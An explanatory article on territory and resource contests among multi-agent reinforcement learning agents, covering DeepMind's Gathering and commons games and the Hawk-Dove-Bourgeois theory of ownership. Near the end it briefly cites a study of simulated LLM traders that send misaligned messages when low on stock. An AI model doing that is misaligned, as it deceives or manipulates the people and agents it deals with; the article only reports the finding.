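# Territory and resource claims among multi-agent reinforcement learning agents

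## Learning agents, contests over resources, and what respect for a prior claim would look like

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several software agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Researchers studying territory put agents into a small simulated world, reward each one for the fruit it picks or the ground it holds, and watch whether the agents fight over the supply, divide it up or leave one another's holdings alone. The main line of work began in 2017 with two apple-gathering games from the AI company DeepMind. Biologists had by then studied the same question in animals for four decades. One of their answers was that two contestants can settle a dispute without fighting if both treat the first arrival as the winner. An undisputed border between learning agents is weak evidence that they have found this rule, because agents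 also keep apart when trespassers get shot or when the map's layout leaves them no reason to meet.

### How the agents learn

An agent in training repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action and gets a numerical reward. Its learned rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy so that the agent collects more reward. Deep reinforcement learning uses a neural network to do this. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026) traces the method to 2013, when a neural network learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen. Three years later AlphaGo, which combined deep reinforcement learning with a search through possible moves, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1.

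*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) describes a commons game for twelve agents. The world is a grid with apples and walls. At each step an agent can move in one of four directions, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam. An agent gets a reward for picking an apple. An agent hit by a beam leaves the game for 25 steps. The hit itself brings no reward or penalty to either agent, but the victim loses time for picking apples, and the shooter has spent time aiming. After 1,000 steps the world resets and a new episode begins.

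Each agent sees only a window of the grid, reaching 20 squares ahead and 10 to either side, in which it appears in blue and every other agent in red. Researchers call such a world a partially observed Markov game. The game has a set of states, an observation function that gives each player its own partial view of the state, and a set of actions and a reward function for each player. It also has a transition function, which takes the current state and everyone's simultaneous actions and returns the probabilities of the next state. "Markov" means that nothing earlier than the current state matters for what comes next. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions for the simpler case of one agent that sees everything, but in the commons game the mapping has to start from the agent's observation.

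Each agent i tries to maximise its expected discounted reward,

V<sub>i</sub> = E[ r<sub>i,0</sub> + γ r<sub>i,1</sub> + γ² r<sub>i,2</sub> + … ],

where r<sub>i,t</sub> is its reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number below 1. Perolat and colleagues used 0.99 by default. At that setting an apple 100 steps away counts for 0.37 of an apple now. At γ = 0.9 it would count for less than a thirty-thousandth. The choice bears directly on territory, since guarding a patch costs apples now and pays in apples later, and an agent with a low discount factor has very little to gain from holding ground.

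The learning itself works through estimates. For every observation o and action a, the agent's network holds an estimate Q(o, a) of the discounted reward that will follow. After each step the agent compares the old estimate with what it has just experienced and corrects it:

Q(o, a) ← Q(o, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(o′, a′) − Q(o, a) ].

Here o′ is the next observation, the maximum is taken over the next actions a′, and α sets the size of the correction. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and otherwise acts at random to explore. In the commons game, the share of random steps fell from 100% at the start of training to 10%.

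Each of the twelve agents does this independently, with its own network and reward. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) explain that each independent learner treats the others as part of the environment and does not reason about what they are learning. If a rival starts shooting near a certain tree, an independent learner registers this as a change in how much reward that part of the map yields. Because all the agents are learning, the environment keeps changing for each of them. The textbook by Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024), *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, treats this as one of the field's basic challenges, along with the problem of which equilibrium a group will settle on when a game has several. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) still starts from the same kind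 of game, with independent policies and the same discounted sum.

Nothing in this learning process refers to ownership. If an agent stays off another's patch, it does so because its own history of rewards favors staying off.

### Hawks, Doves and owners

The classic theory of why anyone would yield to an owner comes from evolutionary biology. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) models two animals contesting a resource worth V. Each animal either fights until it wins or is injured (Hawk), or displays and retreats if the other fights (Dove). Injury costs C, which is written D in the 1976 paper but C in later treatments such as *Limited Cognitive Abilities and Dominance Hierarchy* (2021). When two Hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be injured, so the average payoff is (V − C)/2. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets 0. Two Doves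 get V/2 each on average.

If V = 4 and C = 10, two Hawks earn −3 each, a Hawk earns 4 against a Dove, and two Doves earn 2 each. A population of Doves is unstable because a single Hawk among them earns 4 to their 2, so Hawks spread. A population of Hawks is also unstable because a Dove among them earns 0 to their −3. The population is stable when both actions have the same expected payoff, which happens when the probability of playing Hawk is V/C, here 40%. A Hawk then earns 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a Dove earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. This is less than the 2 each would earn if all played Dove, because in 16% of contests both sides escalate and one of them loses 10.

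In the next version of the game, one contestant owns the resource and the other is an intruder. Maynard Smith (1982), in *Asymmetric games*, a chapter on ownership, added a third strategy called Bourgeois, which plays Hawk as the owner and Dove as the intruder. If each player is the owner half the time, the average payoffs are as follows.

| Payoff to the player using | against Hawk | against Dove | against Bourgeois |
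|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Dove | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Bourgeois | −1.5 | 3 | 2 |

The last column shows each strategy's average payoff against a Bourgeois player. Two Bourgeois players never fight each other, since one is always the owner and the other always yields, and each averages 2. A Hawk that enters this population wins 4 as owner and loses 3 on average as intruder, for an overall average of 0.5. A Dove gets 2 as owner and 0 as intruder, for an average of 1. Both newcomers earn less than 2, so neither can spread. Maynard Smith and Parker call a strategy like Bourgeois "evolutionarily stable", meaning that once nearly everyone follows it, no rare alternative does better.

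The 40% mixture is no longer stable once players can condition on ownership. A lone Bourgeois player in that population earns 1.2, the same as everybody else, but two Bourgeois players who meet earn 2 each, while a player of the old mixture earns only 0.8 against a Bourgeois. The Bourgeois rule can therefore spread even if only a few players start with it.

The result is odd because ownership matters only as a signal, and any other signal that both sides can read would also work. Maynard Smith assumed that the owner values the resource no more than the intruder does and is no more likely to win a fight. He later wrote in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* (1989) that it is "almost as if animals could toss a coin" to pick the winner.

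The opposite rule, playing Dove as owner and Hawk as intruder, is exactly as stable as Bourgeois in this simple model. If everyone follows it, nobody fights and each player averages 2, while a lone Hawk earns 0.5 and a lone Dove 1, all as before. A lone Bourgeois player does worse than either, at −0.5, because it fights over everything it owns and yields everything it could have taken. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* notes that this opposite rule hardly exists in nature, and explaining its absence requires some further difference between owners and intruders. Maynard Smith and Parker proposed that owners have a little more to gain. In that case, a population that starts out ignoring ownership can evolve towards the owner-wins rule but not towards its opposite.

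Reinforcement learners do not automatically favour owners either. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (Foley, Forber and colleagues, 2018) simulated simple learners playing games of the Hawk-Dove type as hosts and visitors. Each agent kept separate weights for how to act at home and how to act away, and raised the weight of actions that had earned rewards. With partners drawn at random and equal stakes, the populations split evenly between Bourgeois and the mirror rule. When the agents also learned whom to visit, the mirror rule won most of the time, even under some payoffs that favoured hosts. This happened because a host that tends to play Dove attracts more visitors, and those visitors learn to play Hawk when they call on it. A host in this model did not get there first and cannot lose its place, so the result is only weak evidence about territory. Still, it shows that learning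 from reward cannot be presumed to lead to respect for the occupant.

### From a payoff table to a grid world

Players in the model start with several things that agents in a spatial game have to work out or do without. Most importantly, Maynard Smith stipulated that both contestants know for certain which role they occupy. In a grid world, no signal identifies the owner, so an agent that is to yield to the first arrival must somehow detect who arrived first.

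In the commons game, an agent mostly cannot tell who reached a resource first. Its policy uses only the current observation and its network has no memory, so when it finds another agent beside a tree, it cannot tell whether that agent has been there for 300 steps or three. All rivals also appear in the same shade of red. The agent could respond to a visible stand-in for ownership, such as a rival already standing among the apples, but a latecomer standing there would look the same. Later environments make prior claims easier to recognize because some agents have a memory of past observations, and in games where agents claim walls by painting them, the paint shows who made the claim.

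Maynard Smith and Parker concluded that fighting returns when information about the signal is poor, since two animals may each take themselves for the rightful winner. With the payoffs above, if each Bourgeois player independently misreads its role one time in five, both escalate in 16% of contests, and the average payoff falls from 2 to 1.2, the same as before the population had the convention.

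Hawk and Dove are also single moves in the payoff table, whereas an agent on a grid can only step, turn and shoot. Fighting means approaching, aiming, firing and returning for the apples, and guarding means staying near an entrance for a long time and giving up fruit elsewhere. For this reason, Leibo and colleagues argued that cooperation is a property of whole policies, and they had to measure it by a proxy, the rate at which an agent fires its beam. Yielding is even harder to measure, because an agent that turns away from an occupied tree may be giving way or heading for a richer tree, and its path can be identical in both cases.

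The experimenter sets V and C only indirectly, through how fast apples regrow and how long a hit keeps an agent out. Bourgeois requires C to be larger than V. When the prize is worth more than the harm from injury, the model predicts that everyone escalates, whoever the owner is. A 25-step absence is a mild injury. An agent that picks an apple every ten steps loses two or three apples to it, while sole use of a good patch for the rest of the episode could be worth dozens. If agents in such a world fight constantly, they may be doing what the theory predicts when injuries are mild, and we learn little from the result about whether they could learn to respect a claim when injuries are severe.

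The model also assumes that every player has an even chance of being the owner next time. But in a world with fewer patches than agents, some agents may be intruders in every contest. Maynard Smith and Parker expected more escalation where the loser is unlikely to find a territory elsewhere, and a learner in that position has the same incentive to escalate.

### Three causes of a peaceful border

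Suppose two agents have trained together for a long time, and each now keeps to its own half of the map. This behavior has at least three possible explanations.

Agents may keep to separate territories because of force. Each has learned that it will be shot if it crosses the boundary, or one agent blocks the only entrance. This is exclusion, and the division of resources depends on which agent is better armed or better placed. Geography can produce the same pattern without any threat. If each half has enough apples and the walk across is long, both agents do best by staying home. This is a partition, and it would look the same if the agents had never met. The remaining possibility is deference to the first holder, in which an agent leaves a patch alone because another agent held it first, even when taking it would otherwise increase its reward.

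Deference to a prior claim is backed by a threat of force, since a Bourgeois owner fights when challenged. In a contest decided by force, the winner is the agent with greater strength or a better position, whereas under the Bourgeois convention the intruder withdraws because the owner arrived first, even when the two are evenly matched and the intruder would win half of all fights.

Four changes to the game pull the explanations apart.

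| Change | Force | Convenient geography | Deference to the first holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| The holder leaves its claim unguarded | Neighbours move in | Neighbours stay away until the patch is worth the trip | Neighbours leave it alone even when it is worth the trip |
| The holder cannot retaliate | Neighbours move in once they have learned this | No change | Neighbours hold back, at least at first |
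| The other agent arrives first | The stronger or better-placed agent still gets the patch | Each agent still goes where the walk is shortest | The patch goes to the new first arrival |
| A stranger replaces the neighbour | The border depends on how the stranger fights | The border holds if the stranger also has enough at home | Whoever came first keeps the patch |

Leaving a claimed patch unguarded tests whether a neighbour respects the claim only if the neighbour would otherwise want the patch. It might ignore a patch of poor fruit whether or not anyone had claimed it, so the experimenter should enrich the patch, or move it closer, until an agent with no competitors would certainly go there. The neighbour must also be able to tell that the patch is taken. If the claim is invisible and the neighbour has no memory, it would enter even if it respected ownership.

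The effect of disarming the owner depends on whether its neighbours are still learning. If researchers switch off the owner's beam after training has finished, the neighbours' policies don't change, and they may keep their distance out of something like habit. If the neighbours keep learning, they will find out that the owner is harmless, and self-interested ones should then stop yielding. In the worked example, taking the prize from an owner that never fights has a payoff of 4, while sharing it has a payoff of 2. The Bourgeois model does not predict deference that outlasts long retraining against a helpless owner. It is fairer to require that agents yield to an equal or somewhat weaker owner that can still fight back.

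The swap of arrival order is the clearest of the four, because it can hold strength, place and value fixed and change only the history. Biologists have long used it. Maynard Smith and Parker report an experiment by Gilbert on swallowtail butterflies, whose males each occupy a hilltop and drive off visitors, usually with little trouble. Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, so that each had been the owner. When he then released both on the same day, they fought a long and damaging contest. The same paper reports that the primatologist Kummer gave a male baboon 15 minutes alone with an unfamiliar female while a rival watched, and the rival then left the pair alone. When Kummer reversed the roles with another female, the male that had previously held back kept possession.

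Later work gives reason not to read too much into one such result. Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, review the best-known case, the speckled wood butterfly, whose males wait for females in patches of sunlight. An early experimenter netted an owner, let another male settle in and then released the owner; the new occupant won every time. In later field observations, however, returning owners usually recaptured their patch after a contest in the air, and in a cage experiment males persisted longer where they had recently met females. Leimar and McNamara think that owners mostly win because they are stronger or more motivated. Maynard Smith had called such differences usually irrelevant because ownership would settle the contest without them. His argument shows that an ownership convention could settle contests, but the butterfly evidence suggests that it often has less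 influence on the outcome in practice.

Maynard Smith and Parker admitted that they could name no real contest in which ownership was wholly unconnected with strength or value. A programmer can simulate one by giving identical agents equal beams and making the apples worth the same to both. Occupancy can still bring an advantage in fighting, since the agent already inside a patch may be facing the entrance with a clear shot.

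Testing an agent with an unfamiliar neighbour controls for a confound that Maynard Smith and Parker raised about birds. Two neighbours that retreat on each other's land may be reacting to past encounters with that particular opponent, which Maynard Smith and Parker's model leaves out. Agents that train together for millions of steps have many such encounters, and their border may hold only between them. A related confound is deference by rank, in which an agent yields to a particular individual wherever they meet. Replacing a neighbour with an agent from a different training run removes both kinds of familiarity. DeepMind's Melting Pot suite, which Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) describe in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, makes such replacements its standard test. However, the stranger has to come from a population with a comparable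 convention. An agent trained among others that take whatever they can reach will provoke fights over any border, including one that both neighbours had respected because of a prior claim.

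## The Gathering game: two agents and one patch of apples

In 2017 Leibo and colleagues put two deep reinforcement learners into Gathering, a small grid world with a patch of apples, and measured how often they fired beams at each other. An agent that picks an apple gets a reward of 1. The apple grows back after a fixed number of steps, N<sub>apple</sub>, whereas regrowth in the later commons game depends on nearby apples. Each agent can fire a beam straight ahead, and two hits take the rival out of the game for N<sub>tagged</sub> steps. Neither agent gains or loses any reward from a hit. Later games have kept this rule. In a five-agent orchard game from *OpenSocialJax* (2026), for example, a zap also leaves everyone's points unchanged.

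Gathering has the same episode length, colours, eight actions, learning rule and default discount factor as the commons game, but an agent sees 15 squares ahead instead of 20. The networks are tiny by later standards, with two hidden layers of 32 units, and each learns from a constantly refreshed store of 100,000 recent experiences.

### Why a selfish agent learns to shoot

At the start of training, both agents act at random, so each fires on about one step in eight. Occasionally one agent hits its rival twice and the rival disappears. The shooter gets no reward for this, but over the next steps it picks apples that the rival would otherwise have taken. Its reward estimates therefore rise for situations with ripe apples and no rival. Because each update includes the discounted value of the best next action, the increase spreads backwards, first to the shot that removed the rival, then to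 the earlier hit, then to the turn that brought the rival into line. After enough repetitions, the agent learns to turn towards its rival and fire.

Whether the habit of shooting the rival gets an agent more apples depends on how many the rival was taking. As a simplified example, suppose the patch has ten apple sites, an agent can pick at most one apple every two steps, and lining up and landing two hits takes eight steps. The rival then stays away for 25 steps and never shoots back.

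| Steps for an apple to regrow | Apples per step when sharing | Apples per step alone | Extra apples while the rival is away | Apples given up while aiming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 3.1 | 1.0 |

When apples regrow in 10 steps, both agents are already picking as fast as they can, so removing the rival only wastes time. At 12 steps, removing the rival gains the shooter some apples, but fewer than it loses by shooting. At 20 steps and beyond, the shooter gains about three apples for each one it gives up. The losses in the last two rows are probably too high, since an agent waiting for apples to regrow loses nothing by taking aim.

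The length of the removal matters as much. If the rival came back after five steps instead of 25, the shooter in the last row would give up 1 apple to gain 0.6.

### The sweep over regrowth and removal time

Leibo and colleagues varied N<sub>apple</sub> to make apples scarce or plentiful, and N<sub>tagged</sub> to make a hit more or less serious. They trained agents for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes, and compared the beam-use rate across settings. This rate is the number of times an agent fires divided by the time both agents are in the game.

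Agents fired their beams often where apples regrew slowly or removals lasted long, and less where apples were abundant and removals were short. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When beam use changed later, it almost always increased.

Agents in Gathering fought more when the removal time, N<sub>tagged</sub>, was high, whereas in the Hawk-Dove model more harmful injuries make fighting rarer. Leibo and colleagues call N<sub>tagged</sub> the "conflict cost", but a long removal also gives the shooter more time alone at the apples. In Hawk-Dove terms, it raises both the resource's value (V) and the harm from losing a fight (C). Biologists can imagine an injury that badly harms the loser without adding to the winner's prize, but Gathering has no setting for that.

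The beam-use rate is also an imperfect measure of aggression because it counts shots, not hits. When apples are scarce, an agent spends more time with none in reach, and it loses nothing by firing and missing then. Such misses could account for some of the extra firing under scarcity, but they are unlikely to account for most of it, because the rules create a direct incentive to remove a rival.

### Patience, experience and network size

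In the same paper, the researchers also varied the agents while keeping the environment fixed. Agents with a higher discount factor, which give more weight to future rewards, were more aggressive, because shooting means giving up apples now to get more later. In the last row of the table, an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values the extra apples at 2.6 and the ones it gives up at 1.0, so it shoots. At 0.9 the figures are 0.5 and 0.7, so it does better to keep picking. This result contrasts with the usual view in the study of cooperation, which is that patience helps because a patient player has more to lose from a rival's retaliation. However, even the patient agents did not learn to fight when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them.

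Enlarging the store of past experiences from 100,000 to a million made agents less aggressive. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a larger store gives each agent more experience of the other's behaviour, which helps them dodge more than it helps them aim.

*Understanding Agent Cooperation*, a summary by Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) for DeepMind's website, reports that agents with larger networks fired more, however scarce the apples were. Larger networks did not make agents more hostile in the study's second game, Wolfpack, where they led to more cooperation. In that game, two wolves chase a prey and earn more if both are close by when one of them catches it. The researchers explain both results by proposing that a larger network is better at learning whichever behaviour is harder. The harder behaviour in Gathering is hitting a moving rival, since an agent can pick apples while almost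 ignoring the other player, whereas in Wolfpack it is coordinating the hunt.

This makes it hard to accept another suggestion in the DeepMind summary, that the trained agents approximate the perfectly rational "homo economicus" of economics. A perfectly rational agent would shoot whenever shooting increased its reward, whatever the size of its network. An agent with a small network may leave its rival alone because it never learned to aim.

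### A payoff matrix estimated from trained policies

Game theorists usually describe conflicts like this one with a two-by-two table in which each player either cooperates or defects. Four numbers fill the table. R is what each player gets if both cooperate, and P is what each gets if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. Leibo and colleagues count a game as a social dilemma if it meets these conditions:

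- R > P, so that both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection
- R > S, so that cooperating with a cooperator beats being exploited
- 2R > T + S, so that mutual cooperation beats an even chance of exploiting and being exploited
- T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both

The Prisoner's Dilemma has both greed and fear. The paper's example has R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by cooperating.

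Cooperating is not a single action in a grid world, so the researchers built the payoff table from trained policies. They classed agents trained with abundant apples and short removals as cooperators, and agents trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. They then drew pairs of policies from these groups, had each pair play one episode and entered the rewards in the corresponding cells. They repeated this until the averages settled, and followed the same procedure for every combination of N<sub>apple</sub> and N<sub>tagged</sub>.

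Some combinations produced no social dilemma, and most of the rest produced a Prisoner's Dilemma. Greed arises because an agent can remove its rival and take all the apples. Fear arises because two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples. A peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets that time, so its payoff (S) is lower than that of an agent in an aggressive pair (P).

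The result matters for the question of ownership. In the Hawk-Dove game P − S equals (V − C)/2, which is positive only when the prize is worth more than the injury. The Bourgeois rule fails under that same condition. So if the estimated tables are right, an owner-wins convention would not have been stable in most of the Gathering dilemmas, even between agents that could tell who had come first. (This treats the choice of policy as a single decision. Players who meet repeatedly and can retaliate have other ways to keep the peace.)

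The fear term may be too large. The peaceful policies were trained in environments where they had little reason to learn to dodge. When matched with a practised shooter in an environment with scarce apples, they may have scored lower than peaceful agents trained there would have, which would lower S. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of test games, still uses a many-player version of the method. It trains cooperators on the group's reward and defectors on their individual rewards, then compares the returns of each type as the number of cooperators changes.

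### Later evidence on scarcity and aggression

The follow-up from the same laboratory also linked fighting to scarcity, but found that the link weakened with training. In the commons game, Perolat and colleagues found that agents first learned to tag one another when apples were very scarce, then did so in increasingly abundant conditions as training continued, possibly because practice made them faster at landing hits. If an agent in the table above needed four steps to land its hits instead of eight, shooting would be worthwhile even when apples regrow in 12 steps.

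Aggression depends on the agents' rewards as well as on scarcity. In *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2018) kept the apple supply the same but added to each agent's reward a fraction, from 0 to 1, of its partner's reward. Higher fractions produced more cooperative policies. At a fraction of 1, an agent values its partner's apples as much as its own, so it has no reason to use the beam unless removing its partner raises the total harvest.

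The recent experiment most similar to the 2017 one is in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026). It uses a Gathering map with ten agents and about 120 apple sites. Apples regrow after 25 steps, and removed agents stay out for 25 steps. A large language model writes a program that all ten agents run, then revises it three times based on its results, so the agents themselves do not learn by trial and error. Some programs divide the map among the agents and never fire, while others assign each agent a vertical strip and add rules for finishing off wounded opponents.

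The map has about 120 apple sites that refill every 25 steps, so it can supply about 4.8 apples per step. In the best configuration, peaceful programs written by Gemini 3.1 Pro collected 4.59. Gallego describes the combat rules as a waste of actions, which is true for a group of identical programs scored on their average reward, because a hit mostly moves apples from one copy to another. A selfish agent on the same map could still gain by removing its neighbours. The experiment shows that peace is efficient under moderate scarcity, which already followed from Leibo's payoff tables, but it doesn't show whether separate learners would learn to be peaceful.

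Other recent work on scarcity concerns language-model agents in quite different settings, and it gives a mixed picture:

- *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined simulated traders. Those low on stock had 1.58 times the odds of sending a misaligned message, but the estimate fell to 1.10, statistically indistinguishable from no effect, when labels from three AI judges were combined.
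- Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, found that reinforcement learning and a mixture of different models made overload worse when a shared resource was scarce. The danger there was too many agents trying to use the resource at once, and not attacks.
- *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed agents in a simulated foraging world. Once they had plenty of energy, GPT-4.1-mini agents settled down inside resource patches, while GPT-4o agents kept exploring.

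None of these repeats the sweep over apple regrowth time and agent removal time. The main evidence for the 2017 result is the original experiment, partial support from the commons game, and the fact that the incentive is easy to derive from the rules.

### No claim to respect

Agents in Gathering cannot own anything. An apple stays on the map until an agent picks it, then disappears. As in the commons game, agents have no visible marks or memory to tell them who was there first. Agents that leave each other alone when apples are plentiful give up nothing of value, so their restraint doesn't show respect for each other's claims. If they fight when apples are scarce, the winner keeps the patch only until the loser returns.

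A program can even divide the map explicitly without giving any agent a prior claim. In one of the peaceful programs that Gallego prints, a variable called "owner" records which agent has the shortest walk to each square, and the program recalculates this from the agents' current positions. An agent that had harvested a corner for 500 steps would lose it as soon as another stood closer. An agent with no ripe apples in its own area waits at the nearest of its own empty sites for the next one to grow. It goes for any apple it can reach, including those in a neighbour's area, only as a last resort.

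A Gathering experiment could test whether agents respect a first arrival's claim if the agents had memory and one reached the patch well before the other, with the order reversed in half the trials. The first arrival would still have little long-term reason to defend the patch, because an emptied site refills on schedule no matter how much the agents harvest. Keeping a rival out would protect the current apples but would not affect the future supply.

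## The commons game: one armed agent holds a territory

In Perolat and colleagues' commons game, an agent that keeps rivals off a patch protects the future supply as well as the apples now on it. Unlike in Gathering, a picked apple can regrow only if other apples remain nearby, so an agent that strips a patch bare destroys it for the rest of the episode. On a large open map, twelve equally armed learners preserved their apples only by shooting one another often enough to reduce the number of harvesters. When only one of the twelve had a beam, it took over an area and harvested it with restraint.

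### The regrowth rule

At each step, every empty apple site refills with a probability that depends on the number of apples within two squares of it.

| Apples within two squares | Chance of refilling at each step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Never refills |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps |

Suppose five apple sites form a plus sign, far from any others, so that each site lies within two squares of the other four. If an agent always leaves three apples unpicked, the two empty sites each have a 5% chance of refilling per step, and the cluster produces an apple every 10 steps on average, or about 100 apples in an episode of 1,000 steps. If it leaves four, only one site can refill and the output halves. If it leaves two, three sites are empty, but each has only a 1% chance of refilling, so the cluster produces an apple every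 33 steps on average. If it picks all five, no more apples grow there until the map resets.

Economists call a supply like this a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep anyone out, and whatever one user takes is no longer there for the rest. The standard prediction is overuse, because whoever picks an apple gets all of it while everyone shares the loss of future growth.

A lone agent does not have this problem. Perolat and colleagues first checked that their learners could manage a supply alone by putting one agent on a map so small that an agent moving at random sometimes picks every apple. It learned to harvest almost optimally, leaving enough fruit for the supply to recover. So when groups of the same learners later ruined their supply, the cause was the presence of other agents, not an inability to learn restraint.

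Later work has kept the rule. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* uses a version with seven agents and six patches, in which a stripped patch never recovers, and describes it as a standard benchmark.

### Four measures of a group

An agent's own reward is a poor guide to how the group is doing, because all twelve agents can get better at picking apples and still end up with fewer. Perolat and colleagues therefore tracked four measures. In the formulas, N is the number of agents, T the number of steps, R<sub>i</sub> the total reward of agent i, and E[ ] an average over episodes.

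- Efficiency = E[ (R<sub>1</sub> + … + R<sub>N</sub>) / T ], the number of apples the whole group picks per step.
- Equality = 1 − Σ<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j</sub> |R<sub>i</sub> − R<sub>j</sub>| / (2N Σ<sub>i</sub> R<sub>i</sub>), which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a common measure of income inequality.
- Sustainability = E[ (t<sub>1</sub> + … + t<sub>N</sub>) / N ], where t<sub>i</sub> is the average step at which agent i picks its apples.
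- Peace = E[ NT − Z ] / T, where Z is the number of steps spent out of the game after a hit, added up over all agents.

Equality is 1 if all twelve agents earn the same and 1/12 if one of them takes everything. Sustainability is about 500 if the group picks apples at a steady rate throughout the episode, and about 250 if it picks at a steady rate but runs out at step 500. Peace is the average number of agents in the game, so it equals 12 when no beam hits anyone and 9 when a quarter of the agents are out at any time.

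Unlike the beam-use rate in Gathering, the peace metric doesn't count shots that miss. It doesn't capture threats either. If every agent stayed at home to avoid its neighbours' beams, peace would be 12, the same as in a group that had never learned to shoot.

### Naivety, tragedy and maturity

In the main run, all twelve agents had a beam 5 squares wide and 10 long. Perolat and colleagues divide the training into three phases.

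The first phase, naivety, lasted about 900 episodes. Agents initially moved at random and picked only the apples they happened upon. This left plenty of apples, so the group's efficiency started close to the highest it would ever reach. The agents gradually learned to head for places with many apples. They also learned not to fire, since hitting another agent gains the shooter nothing when apples are plentiful, and so peace rose.

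Around episode 900, the agents became good enough at picking apples to outpace regrowth, and the phase called tragedy began. When it was at its worst, the apples were gone about 500 steps into each episode, and the group collected less than half as many as when everyone moved at random. No agent could fix this alone, because the next agent to pass would take any apples it left.

The recovery, or maturity, started around episode 1,500, when the agents began shooting one another over the last few apples. They then did so when apples were less and less scarce. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability rose until they slightly exceeded their original levels.

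Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to a drop in the number of agents harvesting at once. Each hit removes an agent from the map for 25 steps, which gives the apples more time to grow back. Agents shoot to get more apples for themselves, but the regrowth also benefits every other agent still in the game.

To test the beam's role, the researchers trained another group without it. Sustainability ended considerably lower, and the agents often used up their apples before the episode ended. The beam seems to have worked mainly by taking agents out of the game. If it had mainly scared them away from patches that others were using, hits should have become rarer as agents learned where not to go, but peace kept falling.

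*Gossip Agents* (2026) restates the finding, attributing sustainability in the game to the exclusion of competitors rather than to voluntary restraint. This fairly describes the 2017 run, but exclusion here means temporary absence from the whole map. The number of active agents can fall without any agent holding a particular piece of ground.

More recent agents have sustained their apple supply with little shooting. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) reports that in a later version of the game, use of the beam fell towards zero under all but two of the algorithms it compares, while apples lasted to the end of the 500-step episodes. A hit in that version moves the target to a random starting place, so agents gain less from firing because it does not reduce the number of harvesters. The paper is about training agents to reach fair outcomes, so its results may not hold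 for purely selfish learners, but they do show that a group can sustain the supply without shooting its members out of the game.

### One beam among twelve agents

Perolat and colleagues next asked whether an agent could keep part of the map to itself. They reasoned that it would need an advantage over the others, so they let only one of the twelve agents fire. They repeated the experiment with different random seeds and recorded how many apples each agent collected and the variance of its position, which shows how widely it roamed.

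The armed agents roamed over a smaller part of the map than the unarmed ones and collected more apples. In a typical episode, the armed agent kept the others out of a region in the lower left corner. The eleven unarmed agents had most of the map and exhausted the apples there, while the armed agent generally maintained a healthy stock inside its territory.

The difference in roaming is weak evidence of guarding on its own, because an agent surrounded by fruit has little reason to leave and agents on bare ground have to search further. The survival of the apples is stronger evidence, because eleven agents that had stripped the rest of the map are unlikely to have left one corner unharvested if they could have harvested there freely.

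A small territory is also easier to defend, because the armed agent has to deal only with the few rivals that come near. To keep all eleven rivals out of the game all the time, it would have to land 11 hits every 25 steps, which would leave it little time to pick anything, although one shot can sometimes hit several agents.

An agent that controls the plus-shaped cluster can benefit from restraint. If it strips the cluster, it gets 5 apples immediately. If it leaves three standing, it gets 2 apples immediately and then 0.1 per step. At a discount factor of 0.99, the later apples are worth 9.9, for a total of 11.9, so a patient agent with sole access does much better by holding back. At 0.9, the total is only 2.9, and even a sole owner would strip the cluster.

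Now suppose that a rival has some chance of arriving at each step and taking whatever is left. The patient agent no longer benefits from restraint once rivals come more often than about every 45 steps. Eleven rivals that each pass by once in 400 steps are enough to cross that threshold. A beam changes this by making such visits rarer or shorter. The armed agent spends a few steps aiming, but a stripped cluster would produce nothing for the rest of the episode.

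### What kept the others out

Perolat and colleagues use the word "owner" in the economists' sense of someone with exclusive access to a resource. An agent with exclusive access has reason to conserve the resource whether its neighbours respect its claim or are unable to get in.

Force is the better explanation here. The researchers chose which agent to arm before any agent had reached a patch, so the ability to hold ground did not depend on who came first. The unarmed agents could not defend a patch even if they had occupied it for hundreds of steps, so they could never act as the owner in the Bourgeois rule.

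All rivals look alike, so an unarmed agent would also have struggled to tell the armed one from the ten harmless ones. It could still learn to avoid a particular corner if the armed agent held that corner episode after episode and the unarmed agent could recognize it from the walls in view.

The threat was mild for the unarmed agents. A hit delays whatever the victim does next by 25 steps, which lowers the value of its future rewards by 22% at a discount factor of 0.99. This would matter to an agent with good ground elsewhere, but the unarmed agents had exhausted theirs, so they had little to lose by trespassing to reach a full patch.

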